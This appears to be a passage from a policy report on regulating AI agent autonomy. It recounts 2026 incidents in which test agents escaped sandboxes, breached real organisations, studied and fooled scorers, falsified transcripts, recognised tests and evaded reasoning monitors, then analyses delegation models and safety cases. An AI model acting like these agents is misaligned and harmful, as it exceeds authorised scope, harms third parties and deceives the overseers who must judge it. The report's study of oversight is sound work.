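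On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began reaching the internet again through a separate flaw, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

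Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about its infrastructure.

Neither OpenAI nor regulators knew about the flaws in the package service. Nobody had reported them before, so a regulator with all of OpenAI's documents would not have found them there. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

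According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. An authority would have lacked information about these signs, but so did OpenAI's own managers. The company acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance, although one of its teams had noticed agents using it in May. The decision of 27 June looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of information, since the responders had the important fact and misjudged what it meant.

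OpenAI had better information than anyone outside the company, but that information had not reached the people making the decision. This is a problem for the argument that only developers can judge safe autonomy, which assumes that a developer's decision-makers know what others in the company know.

Some of the facts were in records that nobody had studied closely. After the attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during a run that helped produce the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model. The test's creators had said that some might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An authority with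 access to the records, and with people able to read them, could in principle have made the same search.

In OpenAI's defence, the main model was a research prototype that it never meant to release, and the test ran without the safeguards used in its products. The company later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely. This is reassuring for customers, but it does not justify the original judgement that agents could safely run without those safeguards because the environment would contain them.

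### Mistakes that a simple check could have caught

Anthropic's misjudgement was more mundane, in that it wrongly believed its test environment was sealed. At the end of July it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The problem dated back to April. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the private firm Irregular had supplied the environment and that a misconfiguration had left it open to the internet. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access.

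Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It also scanned a larger set of transcripts for others and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious. OpenAI reported the same kind of fault in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

This shared ignorance was easy to cure, since somebody could have tested whether the environment could reach a public website. Anthropic's deep knowledge of its model did not help, because its false belief was about a network that another company had configured. The episode also counts against outsiders, since the fault was in an outside firm's environment and two developers that relied on the firm encountered it.

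According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. The break-in happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August, so a legal duty to report incidents would not have produced a report before then. The portal's operator did not know either, but may have been better placed than OpenAI to detect the break-in, since the agent was on the operator's own system.

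### A release that OpenAI called off

Developers have also acted on their knowledge as those who trust their judgement would hope. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, attributes the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

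OpenAI had test results that the public lacked, and it used them well by giving up a planned release. But OpenAI also chose the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and an outsider who knows only that the model failed can't tell how narrowly earlier models passed.

In a safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company expanded six days after publication, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

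### What the UK institute found, and what it missed

AISI had tested Astra before its public release and obtained a less comforting result, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI wanted to know how often the agent would go beyond its assignment and attempt a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It used language models to simulate each hacking test in full, so that nothing the agent did could affect a real system. The filters that normally block hacking were off.

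Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automatic. A hospital that requires its coding agent to ask before deleting anything should make sure a person is there to answer.

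These results do not strictly contradict OpenAI's, because the company was summarising its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI examined one kind of situation with the filters off. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would probably have expected the newer model to be safer in that situation too. This time AISI supplied the missing information without needing to know how OpenAI had trained the model.

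AISI did need to know about earlier incidents, because it built the test around a type of behaviour seen in them. It describes finding failures without any precedent as "an urgent and open technical question". Neither developers nor safety institutes know how to do this.

AISI's own record includes a serious misjudgement. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

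Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. These are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used.

AISI chose these conditions itself, so a developer's secrecy can't explain the problem. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had a warning from its own work, having reported on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into thinking it had to go out of bounds to solve the challenge, much as OpenAI's agents had faced impossible tasks. OpenAI notes that the instructions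 put several systems off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

This was partly a lack of skill in designing tests for the newest agents and partly shared ignorance, since open internet access was common practice in such tests and AISI had not anticipated deception this severe. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, whereas OpenAI let its run continue after the alert of 27 June. But the behaviour had begun three days before AISI's alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

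### Outsiders with inside access

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of developers' internal evidence than most outsiders have. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 carrying out sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, samples of raw data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed a company threshold for autonomy. Key employees answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

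METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitoring would probably reveal any bad intentions. METR replied that a model might act on such intentions without writing them out, though it considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and not enough to make the risk significant. It also disputed Anthropic's claim that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, arguing that weak results could mislead researchers while the model waited for a better opportunity.

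An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, after Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections. METR's access had closed much of the information gap, and Anthropic's argument improved because an outsider had read it closely. The main question left was how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its aims, which neither side could answer. Readers of the public report had less information than METR, because Anthropic had removed some details of how its models differed in scale and ability. METR considered these details relevant to its own assessment but thought the removal was justified.

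It is hard to say whether METR and Anthropic were right. Opus 4 has caused no known catastrophe, but nobody would expect one from such a limited model, even if the reasoning about it had been poor. METR published reviews of later Anthropic risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026. Those reviews will be a better test of both organizations' judgment as the models become more capable.

METR's attacks on developers' defences are easier to score. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI with similar success. These results suggest that outsiders can have the skill to judge developers' safeguards,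 even though the developers built the systems and knew far more about them.

The Hugging Face attack was harder to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned for METR and Redwood from six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was too much to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The researchers also made mistakes themselves, which they corrected with more time. They first took a word that kept appearing in the messages for a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

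Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI, the developer, describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters because a company can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better, but agents that study how their work is judged are a problem for any test.

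They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and an official who planned to judge an agent by its transcripts would need to know which records each statement covers.

The investigators could not trace the behaviour to its origin, because OpenAI set the scope to begin on 26 June. This excluded the earlier incidents in training, where the company itself locates the origin. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.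 According to The Decoder, METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs includes running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators had plenty of skill but were mainly short of information about the training and time to read the material they had.

### Tests that models recognise

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test, as some can. Suppose an unsafe agent misbehaves in 30% of runs and a safe one never does. The unsafe agent's chance of ten clean runs is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten clean runs are strong evidence of safety. Now suppose the unsafe agent recognises the test in 80% of runs and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only 6% of runs overall, and its chance of ten clean runs rises to 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The same record is now much weaker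 evidence, because a safe agent is less than twice as likely as the unsafe one to produce it, down from about 35 times as likely.

A second test that finds no problems adds little evidence if both testers used similar simulations, because any clue that let the system recognize the first test probably let it recognize the second.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name, despite countermeasures. Developers can look for signs that a model suspects a test in its private reasoning, but METR's objection about unwritten reasoning also applies here. OpenAI has also found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in experiments where it told them to try.

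Hacking tests can produce the opposite error, where a model mistakes the real world for a test. Help Net Security describes how three Claude models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 correctly inferred that it was on the live internet, then went back to assuming it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

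A bad result is therefore also ambiguous. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra tests. If Astra guessed that the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure may overstate how often it would attack real ones. If it suspected that someone was checking its conduct, the figure may be too low. AISI is also unsure at what point the agents in its July incident understood that their actions were real. Developers have an advantage here because they hold records of ordinary use, which has fewer signs of a test. Those records would be more valuable to an authority than another simulation.

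### The incidents that become public

The public cases are a selected sample. Each became known because a victim noticed it, a company searched its records and published what it found, or a journalist heard about it. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

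Counting incidents is therefore a bad way to compare developers. A developer that never searches its transcripts will seem safer than Anthropic, which searched millions. AISI had also allowed internet access, which most of Anthropic's runs presumably lacked, so AISI's higher rate (ten bad runs in 122, against Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006) doesn't show that it is the more reckless tester.

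Selection bias affects the successes too. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model made the news, but a decision to release a risky model that happened to do no harm would not. The developers METR has reviewed gave it access, so they are probably not the most careless.

Court cases may eventually reveal evidence that companies did not choose to publish. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the state still has to prove its allegations, so the suit is not yet evidence of how well OpenAI judged its systems. If a court orders the company to hand over internal documents, they could show what it knew at the time, including about any unannounced incidents.

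## When to leave a decision to a better-informed party with other interests

Developers have used their superior knowledge well in some cases and badly in others, and a public authority has to decide in advance how far to rely on it. Patients have the same problem with surgeons, and shareholders with managers. Economists call leaving a decision to a better-informed party with different interests *delegation*, and they have studied for decades when it works better than deciding for oneself. Their models are very simple, but anyone who uses one has to specify how large the conflict of interest is and how much the authority knows, and arguments about AI often leave both vague.

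### A scale for safe autonomy

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures the coding agent's freedom. At 0 a person approves every command, and at 1 the agent works alone for a day with deployment credentials. Let t be the safe level, meaning the level that is best for everyone affected, including a hospital's patients. The developer knows t, but the authority does not and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

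If the agent ends up with autonomy level a, the authority's loss is (a − t)². Small errors do little harm and large ones do a lot, and too much autonomy is as bad as too little. The developer's loss is (a − t − b)², so for the commercial reasons already described, it always wants b more autonomy than is safe, and b measures the conflict of interest. These textbook payoffs also appear in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on strategic communication.

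An authority that decides without information does best to choose 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. This figure has no units and is useful only for comparing arrangements. Two values of b are enough for the comparison, 0.1 for a mild conflict of interest and 0.3 for a serious one.

### Asking the developer

The authority can ask the developer for the safe level, but the developer has a reason to overstate it. Suppose b is 0.1 and the authority believes whatever number the developer reports. If the safe level is 0.5, the developer wants 0.6, so it reports 0.6. The authority can anticipate this and subtract 0.1, but then the developer will add 0.2, and soon the authority can't learn anything from the exact figure.

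Vague advice works better than precise advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in such exchanges the informed party reveals, in effect, only which of several bands the truth lies in. If the developer wants a level 0.1 above the safe one (b = 0.1), there can be two bands, which meet at 0.3. The authority chooses the midpoint of the reported band, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose agent has a safe level of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which it gets. If the safe level is below 0.3, it prefers the result of reporting "low", and if above, "high", so it has no reason to lie. The authority's average loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

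Three bands are possible only if b is below 1/12, and two only if b is below 1/4. When b is 0.3, the developer would report "high" whatever it knew, so the authority learns nothing and still loses 0.083. Crawford and Sobel also showed that advice tends to be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

All this concerns *cheap talk*, meaning statements that a party can make freely and nobody can check, such as a developer's bare assurance that its agent is low-risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists study checkable evidence, such as a log that officials can inspect, separately, under the assumption that a party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

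### Letting the developer decide

If the authority leaves the decision to the developer, the agent always gets t + b, and the authority's loss is b². When b is 0.1, the loss is 0.010, about a third of what it would be after taking advice. So the authority does better by delegating than by taking advice and deciding for itself. The developer goes slightly too far every time, but it uses everything it knows, and its advice would have left most of that out.

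Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that this holds more generally, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the party giving up the decision. In the example, the authority does better leaving the decision to the developer than deciding without the developer's information if b is below about 0.289, the standard deviation of t. When b is 0.3, the authority loses 0.090 by leaving the decision to the developer, slightly more than if it had ignored the developer.

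Developers can argue that autonomy decisions should be left to them because their interests are close enough to the public's. This is a stronger argument than claiming that only they can judge when autonomy is safe, since it doesn't require showing that officials are incapable of learning. However, people dispute whether developers' interests are close enough to the public's.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An official who signs whatever the developer recommends has only formal authority. The public then bears the same loss as under full delegation, but believes that somebody has checked the decision. Aghion and Tirole also point out that delegation has an advantage, because people work harder to gather information when they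 expect to act on it.

### Setting a ceiling

An authority can also delegate part of the decision by letting the developer choose any level up to a ceiling. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström showed that, under the assumptions used here, a continuous range of permitted choices is the best rule for an authority that can restrict the developer's choice but cannot pay it to choose well. Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to much more varied circumstances in *Optimal delegation* (2008) and found that such a range remains best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They applied their results to, among other things, the regulation of a monopolist that knows things its regulator does not.

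The best ceiling in the example is 1 − b. A ceiling c matters only when the developer wants more than c, which happens when t is above c − b. The agent then gets exactly c, so c should equal the average safe level in those cases. Those levels run from c − b to 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c when c is 1 − b. With this ceiling, the authority's loss is b² − 4b³/3 if b is at most 0.5.

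When b is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and the loss falls modestly, from 0.010 under full delegation to 0.0087. When b is 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7 and the loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054. To set the ceiling, the authority doesn't need to know anything about the particular agent. It needs only a rough idea of how risky agents are in general and how much more freedom developers want than they should have.

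The authority has to keep its promise to accept any level up to the ceiling, however. Suppose the developer chooses 0.6, well below the ceiling. An authority that knows b is 0.1 can work out that the safe level is 0.5, and will be tempted to order a reduction. If developers expect this, they will choose a higher level, and their choices will become another form of cheap talk. Fixing the ceiling in law for a definite period makes the temptation easier to resist.

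A good reputation might serve the same purpose. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) studied a long-lived decision-maker that deals with one informed party after another, and found that a threshold of this kind again works best when the conflict is small.

### How much expertise an authority would need

So far the authority has learned about t only from the developer's behaviour. Suppose instead that its own staff can tell which of k equal bands contains t, and that it chooses the midpoint of that band. Its average loss is then 1/(12k²), which does not depend on b because the authority no longer relies on the developer.

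| Arrangement | Loss when b = 0.1 | Loss when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Authority decides after hearing the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Developer decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Developer decides, up to the best ceiling | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Authority's staff can distinguish two bands | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Authority's staff can distinguish three bands | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
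| Authority's staff can distinguish four bands | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |

With a mild conflict of interest, the authority needs three bands to do better than full delegation and four to do better than a ceiling. With a serious conflict, two bands are enough to do better than both, so the authority can rely on cruder expertise when the conflict is larger. Two bands only separate agents that need fairly close supervision from those that can mostly work alone, and an official could probably learn to make that distinction without ever training a model.

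Officials will sometimes put an agent in the wrong band, as AISI's July incident suggests. But when the conflict of interest is serious, an authority that uses two bands could put 13% of agents in the wrong half of the scale and still do as well as it would with the best ceiling.

When the conflict is mild, an authority with modest expertise does better by setting ceilings than by choosing the level itself. Suppose b is 0.1 and its staff can tell only whether an agent belongs in the lower or upper half. If the authority sets a ceiling of 0.4 for the lower half and 0.9 for the upper half, and lets the developer choose any level up to the ceiling, its loss is about 0.0073. The loss is 0.0087 with a single ceiling for all agents and 0.021 if the authority chooses the midpoint of each half. Separate ceilings work better because they combine the officials' rough sorting with the developer's more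 detailed knowledge. When b is 0.3, they are no better than choosing the levels directly, because the developer would always choose the ceiling.

### Where the example is too kind

The example treats too much autonomy and too little as equally bad, but for a coding agent with a hospital's credentials, too much is worse. Suppose it is four times as bad as too little by the same amount. The best ceiling then becomes 1 − 2b, which is 0.8 for the mild conflict and 0.4 for the serious one. With the serious conflict, full delegation now gives a loss of 0.36. An authority that decides blind would now choose a level of one third, for a loss of 0.148, and even the best ceiling is hardly better, at 0.144. With the mild conflict, full delegation still does fairly well, with a loss of 0.04. Where a mistake could spread far beyond the customer, a factor of four is probably too low.

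The size of the conflict of interest, b, is also unknown. If the authority thinks b is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, it will set the ceiling at 0.9 and lose 0.063, instead of the 0.054 it would lose with the right ceiling. If it thinks b is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, it will set the ceiling at 0.7 and lose 0.015, which is worse than having no ceiling at all. An authority that considers the two values equally likely should set the ceiling at about 0.78, slightly stricter than the 0.8 suggested by their average, because large conflicts do disproportionate damage.

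The value of b probably isn't fixed for each company. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a smaller conflict than its critics might assume, but the company may want much more freedom for its agents just after a rival releases something better. For a developer that fears lawsuits, b could even be negative, and a ceiling would then have no effect.

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer knows t. OpenAI's managers did not know what their agents were doing in early July, and on some questions nobody knows the answer. If the developer can tell only which half of the scale t lies in, the authority loses b² + 1/48 by delegating fully. When b is 0.1, that is 0.031, the same as it would lose by taking advice from a developer that knew t exactly. If the developer knows nothing about t, the authority loses b² + 1/12 by delegating fully. An equally ignorant authority would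 do better to decide for itself, because delegating would only add the developer's bias.

Who makes the decision also affects what the developer chooses to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* describes a model in which an expert chooses how much to learn about its own best action and about the decision-maker's. An expert that will make the decision learns what is best for itself. But if it has to advise the decision-maker instead, it knows that self-serving information will be discounted, and in some circumstances this leads it to gather information that is equally useful to both. Delegation may therefore lead experts to learn more, as Aghion and Tirole argue, but less about other people's interests. For example, a developer that has to convince a health regulator has a reason to study what happens to patients when a booking system fails, which it might not do if the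 decision were its own.

### Asking for more than the ceiling allows

Any fixed ceiling will sometimes be too low. When b is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.9, the developer wants more autonomy whenever t is above 0.8. In half of those cases t is above 0.9 and more autonomy would be better, but in the other half t is between 0.8 and 0.9 and the agent already has more freedom than is safe. The cases also split evenly when b is 0.3. A request to exceed the best ceiling is therefore no evidence that the authority should grant it, even though the developer knows whether more autonomy would be better.

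Dessein found that a party that delegates a decision but keeps a veto usually does worse than one that delegates completely, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. A developer that fears a veto has a reason to propose what will pass instead of what it thinks best. This favours requiring approval only where the conflict or the possible harm is large, not for every small change. But in this kind of model, the developer can only make claims that nobody else can verify. A request is more informative when the developer has to support it with evidence that somebody else can check.

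Someone must also decide what to do when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is. Let p be the probability that the extra autonomy is safe, G the gain if it is, and H the harm if it is not. Permission is worthwhile if p × G > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently if p > H/(G + H). If the harm would be nine times the gain, the authority should be more than 90% confident that the autonomy is safe before granting permission. The official who reached 86% after a good outside evaluation would have to refuse.

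The developer seems to be the right party to supply the evidence, since it holds the logs, can run the tests and will earn money if the agent is allowed more autonomy. If the authority had to prove that the agent was dangerous, it would need facts it lacks, and the developer would gain by withholding them. Putting the burden of proof on the developer avoids this, because withholding evidence that the agent is safe would only leave the current limit on its autonomy in place.

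### Safety cases

Some industries already put the burden of proof on the company that wants permission, using a document called a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, similarly stress that the argument applies to a given context. A case for running the coding agent on a shoe shop's website would therefore not cover running it at the hospital.

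The main claim in the hospital's case might be that the agent will cause less than one serious outage per thousand days of unattended work. Smaller claims would support it, each with its own evidence. Logs might show that the agent attempts a destructive command about once in a hundred days, and tests might show that the classifier misses 11% of such commands. That would mean about one harmful command every 909 days, slightly too many to support the main claim. The developer could add a further safeguard, such as an automatic backup, and show how often it works.

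An official can question this argument without being able to build the agent. Multiplying the two figures makes sense only if the classifier misses the commands this agent attempts about as often as it missed those in the test. If the agent tends to attempt the kind of command that the classifier overlooks, the true rate could approach one in a hundred days. A summary saying that the agent had "performed well in safety testing" would hide this weakness.

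Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of each installation be required to submit a safety case to the regulator, and the law soon required operators to obtain the regulator's acceptance. Inspectors had previously mainly checked whether platforms followed detailed rules. Now the operator, which knew its platform best, had to explain how a disaster might happen there and what would prevent it. The regulator needed people who could recognise a bad argument, even if they could not design a platform themselves.

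A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that careful work on it would have revealed the danger. But the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. The review criticised the manufacturer, the independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence's own team, none of which had stopped the flawed safety case.

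A developer whose earlier agents have caused no disaster will be inclined to believe that the next one is safe, and an AI model can now write a long, well-organised safety case in minutes. Officials therefore need to check whether anyone seriously tried to disprove the safety case's main claim. One useful sign is whether the safety work ever led the developer to change the system or abandon a plan.

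### OpenAI's version

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

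Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, the managers in charge of a run would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. That might reduce the conflict of interest a little, since a manager would have something to lose from a careless approval. The guidelines also call for recorded dissents and an account of the remaining risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines and thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubted that completing the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

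The guidelines also cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They would not apply to the hospital's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, stating that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

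The reviewers OpenAI names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore has to persuade other parts of its own organisation, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade a regulator that does not share in its profits. On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations that will examine some of its safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the company's description of their work as "complementing our safety cases", which does not imply the power to reject one.

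At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the test for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. But OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits, and its published perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. A public authority that adopted a threshold defined this way would have formal authority over it, but the developer would keep much of the real authority.

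On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would give the state a larger role. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set the thresholds, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei did not suggest values for the thresholds.

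Both companies now accept, at least in principle, that the developer should have to justify going further, but some politicians want a limit that no safety case could lift. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### What refusal costs

OpenAI has already adopted refusal by default on a small scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert about one of the company's most capable models suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the training run, and it continued.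 Under the new rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop it.

The safeguards cost money. Help Net Security reports that tighter security has significantly delayed OpenAI's research, and that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the work it covers. OpenAI also says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". These burdens are considerable, but the companies that bear them also expect to profit from the systems. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful developer would not lose customers to less careful competitors.

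Refusal harms the public too, by delaying repairs. It also leaves the existing arrangement in place, which may be worse, as human approval turned out to be in Anthropic's classifier study. An authority should therefore compare the proposal with what people will do if it refuses, rather than with a world in which nothing goes wrong.

If nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is safe, refusal by default amounts to a ban until researchers find a way. That seems right for a system that could escape human control, but excessive for a coding agent whose worst likely mistake is a day's disruption that the hospital using it can undo.

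### Permission that expires

An authority that cannot raise its confidence to 90% may be able to reduce the possible harm instead. Suppose it limits the hospital's agent to six hours at a time, requires a technician on call, and ends the permission after two months. If these limits cut the harm from nine times the gain to three times, the required confidence falls from 90% to 75%, and the official who was 86% confident can now agree.

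The trial also produces some evidence for the next decision. A hospital would probably get through sixty days without a serious outage if the true rate were one per thousand days, but it would also have about a 55% chance of doing so if the rate were one per hundred. About 3,000 days without an outage are needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per thousand. Fifty hospitals could supply that in two months if they ran the agent every day and their outages were independent. A flaw that made the agent fail everywhere at once would break that assumption, so starting with fewer hospitals would be wise.

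If the authority may tighten the limits for any reason when the permission ends, the developer has less incentive to search the logs for near misses. It would help if they agreed at the start which results will and will not lead to renewal, and if the authority treated faults the developer reports more leniently than faults the authority finds.

The default outcome if nobody acts before the deadline also matters. Amodei proposes that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance their next frontier models, except for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the agency were too busy to examine the model, the wait would end and developers could go ahead. The hospital's permission, by contrast, would lapse if the authority had too few staff to review the trial in time. The agent would go back to asking for approval, so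 the developer would have a good reason to want the authority to hire more people.

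## Technical capacity inside the state

Hiring more people would help only if they could judge how long an agent may run unattended, which takes several kinds of work. For the hospital's coding agent, officials would have to read the developer's evidence critically, test the agent themselves, investigate if something went wrong, and protect what they learned from theft. A few people could do some of this cheaply, but the rest takes a lot of computing or specialists whom governments struggle to recruit.

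### What the work takes

Reading a developer's evidence takes the fewest resources. Three experienced people could probably find the weak points in the hospital's safety case within a few weeks, and they would need computing only to repeat a test whose result looked odd. Most of all, they need enough experience with agents to notice what the developer left out.

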